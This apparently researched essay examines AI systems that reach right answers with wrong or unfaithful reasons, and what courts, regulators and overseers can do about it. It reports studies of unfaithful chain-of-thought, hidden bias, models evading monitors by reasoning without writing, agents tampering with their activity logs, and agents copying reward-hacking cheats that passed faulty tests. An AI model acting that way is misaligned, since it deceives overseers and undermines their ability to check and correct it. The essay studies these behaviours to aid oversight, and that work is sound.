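American courts are likely to see more such cases as agencies use AI to write rules. ProPublica reported in January 2026 that the Department of Transportation planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. A language model can easily produce a draft that mentions every important aspect of a problem, as *State Farm* requires, and sounds reasonable on each. A judge who reads only the explanation may then find less to object to, even if no official has weighed any of those aspects.

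AI can make a fabrication worse by producing a misleading explanation for it. The judgment in *Pooja Ramesh Singh* describes a British law firm whose junior lawyer accepted an invented quotation from a statute. When the High Court in London asked about it, the firm sent a misleading after-the-fact justification that its AI software had also produced. The judge decided against contempt proceedings because nobody had been deliberately dishonest.

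### How the rules would treat the invented regulation

The courts in these cases applied roughly three rules. Under an "any taint" rule, one invented source is enough to cancel a decision. Under a "material taint" rule, an invented source is enough only if it may have affected the decision or prevents proper review. Under a "result only" rule, an invented source doesn't matter as long as the decision is correct. The table applies these rules, by analogy, to the housing system's letter with the nonexistent regulation and to a refusal of a discretionary hardship grant that cites the same regulation.

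| Rule | Nearest example | Applicant over the income limit | Hardship grant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Any taint** | Supreme Court of India | Canceled | Canceled |
| **Material taint** | Georgia Court of Appeals | Stands, because the law requires a refusal | Canceled if the regulation may have influenced the weighing |
| **Result only** | Andhra Pradesh High Court | Stands | Stands if the reviewer thinks a refusal was justified |

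The Andhra Pradesh court fits its row only loosely because it also checked that the trial judge had stated the law correctly. *Hennepin County* is closest to material taint, though other weaknesses in the policy make it hard to say how much the citations mattered.

Under the any-taint rule, the applicant who is over the limit is only refused again, with a better explanation. For the hardship grant, the result-only rule lets a reviewer approve a judgment that nobody has properly made. The material-taint rule avoids both problems, but the reviewer has to decide what the fake source influenced. For an AI system, that may require running the case again without the source.

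### A right to the true reason

All three rules concern whether a decision stands. Some laws instead give people a right to an accurate explanation but don't overturn the decision. Under the U.S. Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender that refuses someone credit must give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The regulation that implements the act requires the principal reasons, and its official commentary requires them to accurately describe the factors the lender considered or scored. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

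This rule prohibits unfaithful reasons. If a real lender's system behaved like the model in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment, the notice could be false even if the debts it cited would have justified a refusal. The applicant could sue for damages over the notice, but a defective notice does not oblige the lender to make the loan.

To meet the duty to give reasons, a lender must know what drove its decision. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, said that lenders could not excuse a vague notice by claiming that their algorithm was too complex to explain. The duty comes from the statute and the regulation, so it remains in force even if the regulator changes its guidance. A lender whose model gives unreliable explanations of its decisions would therefore have to find the reasons by testing the model, or use a simpler one.

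European data protection law takes a similar position. An Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because an automated assessment had rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which made the assessment, would not tell her enough about how it had reached the rating. In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the EU Court of Justice ruled that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data.

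The Court said that a complicated formula would not satisfy this duty, because she could not understand it. It suggested that the firm might tell her how much the result would have changed if her personal data had been different. This is much like changing the postcode on a housing application and running it again, except that the firm has to run the test for the applicant. A firm that claims an explanation would reveal trade secrets must show the information to a court or regulator, which then weighs the competing interests. The ruling binds courts throughout the EU, but it concerns automated decisions, so an organization may try to avoid it by having a person approve each one.

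Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies when a person uses the output of certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision with legal or similarly serious effects. Anyone affected who believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. These systems include those that assess credit and those that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits, so in Europe the housing system would be among them.

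The AI Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for Article 86. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Act's main requirements for high-risk systems, which include keeping records of how a system operates. Without those records, an organization could owe someone an explanation but have little to base it on except the system's own account. Article 86 also has no rule for what happens to a decision if the explanation turns out to be false. A refused applicant who learns that the real reason was a postcode would have to challenge the refusal under another law.

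## How often does an AI reach a right answer with a wrong or unfaithful reason?

Published rates run from about 1 percent to about half, and much of that spread comes from what each study counts as a flawed reason and how it chose its questions. Researchers test for wrong reasons and unfaithful reasons separately, so no single figure covers both.

### Unsupported steps in reasoning about documents

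For GRACE, Pham and colleagues gave ten language models questions and the documents needed to answer them, and told the models to reason step by step and cite the documents. Some questions required linking facts from several Wikipedia passages. Others came from graduate admissions and civil service exams and required deductions from a single passage. A step failed if it contradicted the documents or made a claim they didn't support, either directly or through a valid deduction.

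People labeled 437 pieces of reasoning, and among those with at least one failed step, 49.5 percent still reached the right answer. The rate was similar for the exam questions (47.3 percent) and the Wikipedia questions (51.6 percent). Three language models had first judged every step in about 160,000 pieces, and the researchers chose the 437 from those on which the models tended to disagree. Four annotators worked in pairs, labeling each step independently, and a fifth person settled their disagreements.

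Pham and colleagues call a failed step "unfaithful", but they mean unfaithful only to the supplied text, so the 49.5 percent figure is about wrong reasons. The labels do not show whether a failed step contributed to the answer.

The figure is probably somewhat too high. Judges tend to disagree about slight flaws, which are less likely to make an answer wrong. The exam questions are multiple choice, so a model with a bad argument can still pick the right option by luck. The standard is also strict, because a step fails if it uses outside knowledge, even when that knowledge is true. For example, a step fails if the passage mentions Lyon and the model adds from memory that Lyon is in France. An official who may decide only on the evidence in the file might want that strictness, but someone who just needs the answer would not.

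The rate is also awkward for an overseer to use, because it measures how often reasoning known to be flawed comes with a right answer. An overseer who has confirmed that an answer is right wants to know how often right answers have flawed reasoning behind them.

### Right answers in physics

*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) provides the data to work out both rates. The study used 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard questions in many disciplines, and left out multiple-choice questions to reduce lucky guesses. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each wrote one solution per question in numbered steps, for a total of 237. Any errors in the solutions were the models' own, not inserted by the researchers.

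They then looked for the first false step in each solution. A step was false if it made an incorrect claim about the problem, the physics or mathematics, or the solution's earlier steps. A model could try an approach and drop it without penalty, and a plausible claim did not count as false just because the model had not proved it. Physicists checked 174 of the 237 solutions. Separately, two AI models debated all 237. The lead author settled the disagreements without seeing which side had proposed which label.

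| | No false step | At least one false step |
|---|---|---|
| **Right answer** | 130 | 24 |
| **Wrong answer** | 0 | 83 |

Of the 154 right answers, 24 (about 16 percent) came from solutions with a false step. Of the 107 solutions with a false step, those 24 make up about 22 percent. This second figure is the one comparable to GRACE's rate, and it is less than half as high. That may be because a physics problem with an exact answer is harder to get right by luck.

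Yeadon and colleagues sorted the 24 solutions by how the false step affected the argument. In eight, the model made the mistake while exploring an approach, or corrected it before the end. In seven, the mistake was in a side claim that the answer did not need. Another seven contained an arithmetic or algebra slip too small to affect what the question asked for. The argument for the answer failed in only two solutions.

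One of those two questions asked how a mute changes the sound of a violin, specifically whether a resonance frequency in a model of the instrument goes up or down. The AI answered "down", but its argument was about the amplitude. The frequency also goes down, because the mute adds mass, so the answer was right.

The other question, from a theory with extra dimensions of space, was how many values in a certain list are below 14. The AI argued that every value except zero occurs exactly twice, and counted three values, zero and one pair. The pair is really two different values, about 11.79 and 11.85, but both are below 14, so the count was correct. With a cutoff of 11.8, the same argument would have given a wrong count.

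All 24 solutions make a false claim and so contain a wrong reason in the broad sense, but in 22 of them the claim did not matter to the answer. American courts treat a similar mistake by an agency as harmless when it clearly had no bearing on the decision. An overseer who rejected every solution with a false step would throw out 24 right answers to catch two bad arguments. Those two are 1.3 percent of all the right answers, though two cases are too few to generalize from.

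The count of 24 is uncertain. The physicists and the AI debate agreed in only 79 percent of the cases both had examined on whether the solution contained an error, and when both named a faulty step, they picked the same one about half the time. The lead author had to decide the label for 16 of the 24. Even experts who read every line of a derivation can therefore disagree about whether it contains a mistake, so an ordinary overseer could not be expected to judge it reliably.

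Yeadon and colleagues examined 99 questions from the benchmark and found that the official answer to 16 of them was incorrect or made no physical sense. They corrected the answers to 14 of the 79 questions they kept. A program that checked only final answers against the original key could have marked some correct solutions as wrong and rewarded a model for repeating the benchmark's mistakes.

### Planting a hint

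None of these labels can reveal an unfaithful reason, because a model can write a flawless derivation even if it reached its answer some other way. In the most common test for unfaithfulness, researchers ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is (A). If the model switches to (A), the hint probably caused the switch. The researchers then check whether the chain of thought mentions the professor.

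A model may also switch answers by chance, so one switch is weak evidence that it used the hint. *Hint based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work on*, a LessWrong post, describes the usual safeguard of checking that models switch to the hinted option much more often than to the others.

Turpin and colleagues made this kind of test well known in 2023, when they found that language models could base an answer on a cue in the question and then write a plausible justification that left the cue out. At the time, models wrote out their reasoning mainly because users asked them to. Developers have since trained "reasoning models", which write a long chain of thought before every answer, and one might have hoped these models would be more open about such cues.

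In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether reasoning models mention the hints they rely on. The models often mentioned the hint in fewer than 20 percent of the cases in which they had relied on it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites this result as part of what it calls extensive evidence of unfaithfulness, but also notes that reasoning models still do better on such tests than models without reasoning training.

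Leaving out a hint may not make the reasoning unfaithful. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that the hint test assumes a model's internal computation can be written out as a neat series of steps. If it cannot, every written account will omit something, and an omission alone does not show that the rest is false. The model may have worked through the problem as it described and also given the professor's opinion some weight.

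This is a fair objection to treating every omission as a fabrication, but it is weaker when the omitted factor decided the result. The hint test counts only cases in which the answer changed after the hint appeared, so the hint made the difference. Similarly, if an applicant's postcode changed the decision, a letter that mentions only income misleads the applicant, even if the system also considered income. The objection does suggest that the hint test detects incomplete reasons more reliably than invented ones.

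The test may also be less useful for newer models. According to Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4, quoted in the LessWrong post, that model used the hints "substantially less frequently" than earlier models, and hardly ever in some settings. If a model ignores a hint, the test can't show whether it would have disclosed using it. As its title indicates, the post disputes that hint tests have stopped working. Either way, a model that has learned to ignore a professor's remark may still be influenced by a factor that nobody planted, such as an applicant's religion.

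Hint tests also provide little information about how often right answers come with unfaithful reasons. The hint can point to a correct or an incorrect option. The usual score is the share of answers switched to the hinted option whose reasoning mentions the hint, whether or not the answer is correct.

### Altering the reasoning

Testers can also change the reasoning instead of the question. Suppose the housing system writes in its chain of thought that the applicant earns $42,000 and is over the limit. A tester changes this to say that the applicant earns $30,000 and qualifies, then lets the system continue. If the system still refuses the applicant without explaining why, the written reasoning about income probably did not cause the refusal.

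*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) explains that reasoning may be sufficient, meaning it leads to the answer, without being necessary, meaning the model used it to get there. A reader cannot tell from the text alone whether the model used it.

Han, Lee and Do (2026) did this on a large scale in *RFEval*, with 7,186 test items covering seven kinds of task, including mathematics, programming, legal questions and judging whether a scientific paper should be accepted. They used twelve open models, which anyone can download and run, because companies that sell access to their models often make it hard to edit the chain of thought.

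Each model first answers a question normally. It then gets the same question with a flawed passage inserted at the start of its chain of thought. OpenAI's o3 model wrote these passages, each with a subtle mistake that leads to a particular wrong answer. The tested model continues from there. Finally, o3 identifies which conclusion the reasoning, the explanation (if there is one), and the answer each support.

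If $o$ is the normal output and $o'$ is the output after the insertion, the model passes when

$$\chi(o) = 1, \quad \chi(o') = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad \kappa(o, o') = 1$$

Here $\chi$ is 1 if all parts of an output support the same conclusion, or if a later part changes the conclusion and identifies the mistake that prompted the change. $\kappa$ is 1 if the insertion changed the reasoning's conclusion or the answer. Han and colleagues count only cases in which the inserted passage argues against the model's original conclusion, because otherwise an unchanged output would not show whether the model had ignored the passage.

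The models failed in 49.7 percent of these cases. The most common problem was an inconsistent output after the insertion. For example, a model might follow the flawed passage to its wrong conclusion and then give the right answer without explaining the change, which Han and colleagues call a silent correction. It is as if the housing letter gave reasons why the applicant qualified and then refused the benefit.

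The models passed 24 percent of the time in programming, 28 percent in mathematics and 70 percent on legal questions. Han and colleagues suggest that in mathematics a model has to repair the planted error to finish the problem, and often does so without mentioning it, whereas a legal argument can reach a defensible conclusion by several routes. The mathematics result is a little worrying because that is where an overseer might most expect the written steps to match the model's actual reasoning.

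Individual models ranged from 73 percent for Qwen3-32B to 26 percent for Magistral-Small. Larger models were not consistently better, and how a model was trained seemed to matter more than its size. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers found no clear connection between accuracy and passing the test (the correlation was 0.09). High accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a model's stated reasons produce its answers.

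The 49.7 percent figure does not measure how often models give unfaithful reasons in normal use. Inconsistent outputs were comparatively rare before the researchers inserted anything. The formula, as written, also fails a model that notices the planted mistake, says so and goes back to its original answer, because neither its conclusion nor its answer has changed. Most people would consider that a good response. Han and colleagues report that failures of $\kappa$ were a smaller part of the total than inconsistency, so this scoring rule does not explain most of the result, but it makes the exact figure hard to interpret.

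Testing faithfulness by altering the reasoning can give a different result from testing it by planting a hint, even for the same chain of thought. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, planted cues and tracked how a model's confidence in its answer changed as it wrote. Some models that had learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model often changed their initial answer while reasoning, so the writing influenced them. Yet reasoning that didn't mention a cue could still affect the model's confidence. A chain of thought can therefore help produce an answer but omit another factor that influenced it.

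### A car that says it will stop

When an AI system takes actions, testers can compare them with its explanations. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) studied Alpamayo-R1, a driving model from NVIDIA. The model uses camera images to produce a planned path for the car and a written explanation, such as that it is stopping for a pedestrian. Separate parts of the system produce the path and the explanation, so the design doesn't guarantee that they match.

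The researchers ran the model three times on each of 100 driving scenes. Its explanations were much less reliable about speed than about sideways movements. When the explanation was to stop, the planned path kept going in 37.9 percent of cases. Explanations of sideways movements, such as keeping in lane, always matched the path.

The overall fidelity score of 42.5 percent averages one score for whether the planned action matched the explanation (49.6 percent) and another for how well the objects in the explanation matched those in the scene (35.3 percent). The second score falls with every relevant object the explanation leaves out. In a third of the scenes, the explanation left out a pedestrian. The model may have failed to see the person, which would be alarming, but a short explanation might also omit someone on the sidewalk. The mismatched stops are better evidence of unfaithful explanations,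 because the model stated one action and planned another.

Mayumu and colleagues also blurred the front camera's images and covered a tenth of the picture. In 14.3 percent of these runs, the path changed while the explanation stayed word for word the same. In 83.4 percent, both changed, and the researchers counted those runs as faithful. That seems generous, because changing only the random seed, the number that starts off the model's random choices, changed the explanation in 88 of the 100 scenes. An explanation that changes so easily may change along with the path by coincidence.

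Many of the poor explanations came with acceptable driving. The researchers rated the match between explanation and action as low in 53.3 percent of runs, but only 7 percent of the planned paths were more than five meters, on average, from the recorded path. So in at least 46 percent of runs, the explanation matched the action badly but the path was still within five meters on average. Five meters is a lax standard on a real road, and the researchers tested one model in 100 scenes.

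### When the model needs its written reasoning

In many of the cases so far, the model did not need the chain of thought to get its answer. For example, it can follow a professor's hint without working anything out. Written reasoning may be more trustworthy when a model cannot do the task without it.

Emmons and colleagues and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, both argued in 2025 that a model's reasoning tends to be faithful if the model needs it to perform well (both are cited in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, 2026). METR gave models questions that they could not feasibly answer without a clue, and varied how much work it took to use the clue. When a model had to reason in writing to use the clue, its chain of thought "almost always" contained enough for an automated monitor to tell that the model had used it, according to METR's *June August 2025 progress report* (2025).

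METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* proposes thinking of a chain of thought as a scratchpad rather than the model's story about itself. Someone doing long division on paper does not write down every thought, but an observer can still tell from the paper that they are dividing. METR considers complete faithfulness a very high bar that most safety analyses may not need. This is reassuring for an overseer who fears that a system is carrying out a complicated plan.

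METR's result is less reassuring for the postcode version of the housing case, because it is about complex reasoning and discrimination can be very simple. A system could prefer some postcodes without writing out any reasoning. The same goes for religion in Arcuschin and colleagues' loan experiment, where the bias changed only a few close decisions.

A model may also need to write something before it answers without needing those particular words. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) points out that models do better on some tasks if they can first produce meaningless filler, such as a row of dots. The extra tokens give the model more computation. So even a model that depends on writing could do part of its reasoning without showing it in the text.

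The length of the written reasoning doesn't show whether it produced the answer either. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* describes research by Boppana and colleagues in which models kept reasoning long after they had settled on an answer, so the later part of the chain of thought did not determine that answer. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, how much the written reasoning contributes to the answer depends on how hard the task is for the model.

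*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* argues that there is little reason to expect unfaithful reasoning to fade as models improve. There is some evidence that larger models give less faithful explanations, and none that training a model to perform better also encourages faithful explanations. A more capable model may write more convincing explanations without making them more faithful. If METR is right that faithfulness depends on whether a model needs to write out its reasoning, explanations could also become less faithful, because a newer model may no longer need to do so on tasks that required it before.

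### Models that need it less

In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

AISI measured how hard a mathematics problem a model can solve without writing out any steps, rating difficulty by how long a strong competition student would need. It estimated that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can solve problems that would take such a student about 40 minutes. The earlier models it tested reached at most about 6 minutes, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

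*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reaches a similar figure with a different, broader set of tasks. It estimates how long humans take on tasks that the model completes half the time without a chain of thought. The answer is probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could be as little as 8 minutes or as much as an hour. The estimate is imprecise because the model solved nearly every task in the set. The same forecasters had used data up to April 2026 to predict that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

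A human official could decide a housing application with a short file in well under 40 minutes. A model like GPT-6 Astra might therefore be able to make the whole decision without writing out a chain of thought. METR's reassurance would then still apply to long and difficult tasks, but not to routine decisions like this one. The comparison is rough, because mathematics problems and benefit files are different kinds of work.

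OpenAI has also reported that its models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's report on GPT-6 Astra, which describes a "substantial decrease" in how well the model's chain of thought can be monitored. Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI link better base models to better unwritten reasoning, and found that some changes in a model's architecture improve it too. They also measured how well a model can control what it writes. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, could increase that control, and so could training on text written by models. The researchers call their measures of unwritten reasoning and control imperfect, but conclude that chains of thought will become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

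If models can control what they write in their reasoning, they could leave things out deliberately rather than by accident. When AISI told models to omit certain content from their reasoning, recent models did so better than earlier ones, although they still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Those models were following instructions. In a case closer to ordinary behavior, OpenAI found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told that a monitor was watching.

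However, some evidence suggests that a model's reasoning can still reveal misbehavior. OpenAI reported that agents running on GPT-6 Astra had tried to tamper with records of their own activity, but their reasoning about it remained visible. METR found no sign that the model had succeeded in falsifying its reasoning. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially for misbehavior that requires a lot of reasoning, but sees no indication that the trend will reverse on its own.

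None of this work measures how often a model in ordinary use gives a right answer with an unfaithful reason. To measure that, researchers would need a large sample of real decisions, a reliable way to tell which were right, and knowledge of what influenced the model in each one. They can rerun a housing application with a different postcode to see whether the decision changes, but only if someone suspects that the postcode matters. AISI's figures also don't show how often models omit part of their reasoning without being asked to.

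## What does a bad reason reveal about the decisions that come next?

The strongest argument for reason-bound review of AI concerns decisions the system has not made yet. Suppose the invented housing system refuses everyone from one postcode. For now, almost every household there earns more than the $38,000 limit, so nearly all of these refusals are correct. When a block of cheap apartments opens there, the system will start refusing families who qualify, and the city will have had no warning from the record of correct refusals. A bad reason in one of the earlier letters might have prompted someone to check how the system decides.

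A bad reason can be evidence that later decisions will be wrong, even if it did no harm in its own case. But this is true only if systems that reach right answers by an unreliable method give bad reasons more often than systems that use a sound one. AI systems that were right for the wrong reason are easy to find, but it is much harder to show that their stated reasons would have revealed the problem.

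### Right until conditions change

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). About 34 percent of the Mount Sinai images showed pneumonia, compared with 1 percent of the NIH images. The researchers measured how often a network ranked a random image with pneumonia above a random image without it, so guessing would score 0.5. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from those sources but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

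The network had probably learned to recognize the hospital. Networks could tell whether an image came from NIH or Mount Sinai more than 99.9 percent of the time, and ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without looking at the lungs, scored 0.861. The researchers then chose training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one. Training with the tenfold difference raised scores at those two hospitals but not in Indiana.

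This is shortcut learning. *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (2026), following Geirhos and colleagues, describes it as relying on rules that work on benchmark data but fail when conditions change. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found it in networks that detected COVID-19 from X-rays. They copied the approach of several published systems, taking positive X-rays from scientific articles and websites and negative ones from a single hospital. The networks lost half of their predictive performance at new hospitals. One cue they used was the small marker that shows which side of the body is which. When the researchers swapped the markers between a positive and a negative image, the predictions shifted.

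Testing at another hospital may not expose a shortcut, because some shortcuts work there too. The COVID-19 networks also used the patient's position in the image, and that cue worked in both datasets.

None of these networks gave reasons in words. Researchers found the shortcuts by altering images and by mapping which regions affected the score. Such maps can mislead. *Mask of Truth* points out that a network may focus on the right part of an eye photograph but use the wrong feature within it.

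Language models give reasons for their answers, and a reason can sometimes show that the model took a shortcut. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 175 medical questions that clinicians said could not be answered without the accompanying image. OpenAI's GPT-5 still answered 37.7 percent correctly without the images, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. In another test, the researchers replaced the images in 40 questions so that a different option became correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3 to 51.7 percent, though some of the new images may have been harder to read. When the researchers asked models to explain correct answers, some explanations described images the models never received. An overseer who knows the image is missing can immediately reject such an explanation.

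In other cases the explanation looks fine. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it used patterns in the wording to beat the leading image-reading models and outscore radiologists by more than 10 percent on average. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the official ones, so a doctor who read only the answers and explanations would have had no reason to suspect that the model could not see the X-rays.

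### How much one bad reason can change

Suppose 1,000 cities each buy a housing system. In 800 of them, the system uses a sound method that is correct 95 percent of the time, in both familiar and new conditions, and gives a bad reason 10 percent of the time. In the other 200, it uses a shortcut that is correct 90 percent of the time in familiar conditions but only 40 percent of the time in new ones, and gives a bad reason 50 percent of the time. Suppose also that, within each method, bad reasons are equally common with right and wrong answers.

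Each system decides one familiar case, and 940 get it right: 760 sound systems and 180 that use the shortcut. A city that knows only that its system was right should put the chance of a sound method at 760/940, or 0.81, hardly more than the 0.80 it started with. Its expected accuracy in new conditions is

$$\frac{760 \times 0.95 + 180 \times 0.40}{940} \approx 0.84$$

If the city also notices a bad reason, its system is one of only 166, of which 76 use a sound method and 90 use the shortcut. The chance that its method is sound falls to 76/166, or 0.46, and expected accuracy in new conditions falls to 0.65.

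| What the city knows | Chance of a sound method | Expected accuracy, familiar cases | Expected accuracy, new conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| Right answer, good reason | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Right answer, bad reason | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.65 |

More right answers in familiar cases would help little. Ten in a row would raise the chance of a sound method only to 0.87, because the shortcut is nearly as accurate in those cases. But if a city expects next year's applications to resemble this year's, the bad reason is a small concern, because it lowers expected accuracy in familiar cases by only about two percentage points.

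The result depends on the gap between 10 and 50 percent. If both kinds of system gave bad reasons equally often, a bad reason would leave the figures at 0.81 and 0.84. If the shortcut systems gave bad reasons 20 percent of the time instead of 50, the figures would be 0.68 and 0.77.

The assumption that bad reasons are equally common with right and wrong answers is unrealistic and probably understates the effect. Every wrong answer that Yeadon and colleagues checked in their physics study came with a false step. If that were true of the housing systems too, and the overall rates of bad reasons stayed the same, fewer of the sound systems' bad reasons would accompany right answers. A system that gave a right answer with a bad reason would then have a 0.33 chance of using a sound method.

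### Do reasons track methods?

The rates in the example are invented, and the evidence about real models is indirect. The most encouraging comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for instance, a patient, and asked for a yes-or-no judgment with an explanation. Other models then had to predict what the first model would say about a similar patient, both with and without reading its explanation. If $A_0$ is the accuracy of these predictions without the explanation and $A_1$ the accuracy with it, the score is

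$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

which is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered. It ranged from 11 to 37 percent, so explanations do carry some information about how a model will decide the next case.

Much of that information may not come from the model's knowledge of itself. When the researchers substituted an explanation from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. In a different test, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (*Would this change your answer?*, 2026) found no advantage from self-knowledge. They trained two models to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own behavior and each other's, and each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself.

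A model's answer can also fail to depend on its stated reasoning. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) describes a model that reasoned that a star had exhausted its hydrogen and become cooler, and gave an answer that fit. When the researchers changed the reasoning to say that the star had gained hydrogen and become hotter, the model gave the same answer. In another example, a negligible change to the question changed the answer, although the original reasoning still applied.

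A model can give a good reason from memory. For *PHANTOM RECALL*, Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025) altered 25 well-known logic puzzles so that the answers changed. Leading models from 2024 and 2025 were almost perfect on the originals but much worse on the altered versions, where they often repeated the stock solution with an explanation that no longer fitted. An overseer who saw only the original puzzles could have wrongly concluded from a flawless explanation that the model had worked out the answer.

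Sometimes whether a model fails depends more on the question than on the model. Ishraq, Nahid and colleagues (2026), in *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?*, studied whether models that solve an olympiad problem still succeed when someone rewrites it. In all 20 cases where two of the four open models had a rating on the same problem, both models' answers held up or both broke down, though the sample is small. The models usually failed because the rewrite added a premise that contradicted the rest of the problem, and they often didn't notice the contradiction. In a related test, one model missed the contradiction in all 274 attempts. A housing system with the same weakness could explain a thousand ordinary refusals perfectly and then fail on the first file in which the payslip and the tax return disagree.

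Applying its ideas consistently doesn't make a model safe, either. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, asked ten models to produce something with a given property, such as a valid explanation, and then to judge whether it had that property. Models whose judgments matched their own output more often also reproduced more of a set of physician-confirmed clinical mistakes. This is only a correlation across ten models, but it makes sense, since a model can apply a wrong idea consistently.

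In the physics study, most of the false steps behind right answers did not affect the argument for the answer, so many bad reasons are probably weak evidence about the method. A bad reason should count for more when the answer depends on it. A misspelled street name in a letter reveals little about how the system decides, but a refusal based on a nonexistent deadline suggests that something is wrong with how it reads files.

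### Is an unfaithful reason worse than a mistaken one?

A mistaken reason can be more useful than an unfaithful one because it can help the city find other decisions with the same fault. If the housing system misread a date stamp and its letter gives the missed deadline as the reason, the city can find the error and reopen every other application with the same kind of stamp. But if the system decided by postcode and its letter cites income, the letter doesn't help the city discover that postcodes were used.

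The system behind the unfaithful letter will not necessarily make more mistakes. Its preference for certain postcodes may decide only the close cases, while a system that cannot read date stamps may refuse eligible families across the city.

Deliberate concealment would be a separate and more serious concern, because it would cast doubt on the other letters too. A system that hides a shortcut well will give reasons that look good. Suppose the shortcut systems in the worked example gave recognizably bad reasons only 5 percent of the time, half as often as the sound systems. A right answer with a bad reason would then raise the chance that the method was sound, to 0.89. An overseer who still treated bad reasons as a warning would investigate the wrong systems.

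So far, there is little evidence that ordinary unfaithfulness is concealment. Mayne and colleagues looked at explanations that led every predicting model to the wrong prediction, roughly 5 to 15 percent of cases. In one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It let the car go straight, citing the principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

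That example, which looks like a hidden bias, was not typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, their explanations were misleading more often if the two cases differed in education or occupation, but not if they differed in race, sex or age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they used relevant factors. The models had no obvious incentive to mislead in these tests, and the researchers leave open what happens when a model has one.

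One unfaithful reason is weak evidence that a model is concealing something. A pattern would be stronger evidence, especially if the model leaves out the factors an overseer would object to. The loan model in the experiment by Arcuschin and colleagues fits that description because it never cited religion, though it may not have left religion out as a strategy.

### Does rejecting bad reasons deter them?

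Courts hope that officials who expect to lose over a bad explanation will take more care next time. A language model in use does not learn from a rejection as an official might, because its weights, the internal numbers that training adjusts, stay fixed. Developers can use rejections in later training. Without that training, a rejection can influence the model only through its input, such as a shared record of earlier work.

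In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested that kind of influence in 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. The agents received programming problems in which one test expected a wrong answer, so correct code would fail it. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the faulty test. In most experiments the agents could also read their teammates' submissions, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted them.

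When the record showed only honest work, 4 percent of agents cheated, compared with 94 percent when it showed an accepted cheat. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 34 percent of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Copying fell only from 96 to 68 percent when the record stated that an audit had overturned the cheat's acceptance and penalized the cheater.

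Rejecting a cheat led to less cheating than accepting it, but still more than if nobody had seen the cheat. Vaid offers two explanations. An "accepted" label may work as permission, which a rejection withdraws. The record also contains working code that passes the faulty test, and that code is just as useful to the next agent even after rejection. Some agents wrote that they had copied a cheat because the system accepted it, but Vaid gives more weight to the experiments that changed the labels, since a model's written reasoning can omit the real cause.

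After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20 percent of agents cheated if the existing cheat had no label, but 82 percent did if the system had already accepted it. An overseer who wants to stop a bad practice from spreading should therefore act before the system first accepts it, and perhaps delete the rejected work from the shared record, though Vaid has not tested deletion.

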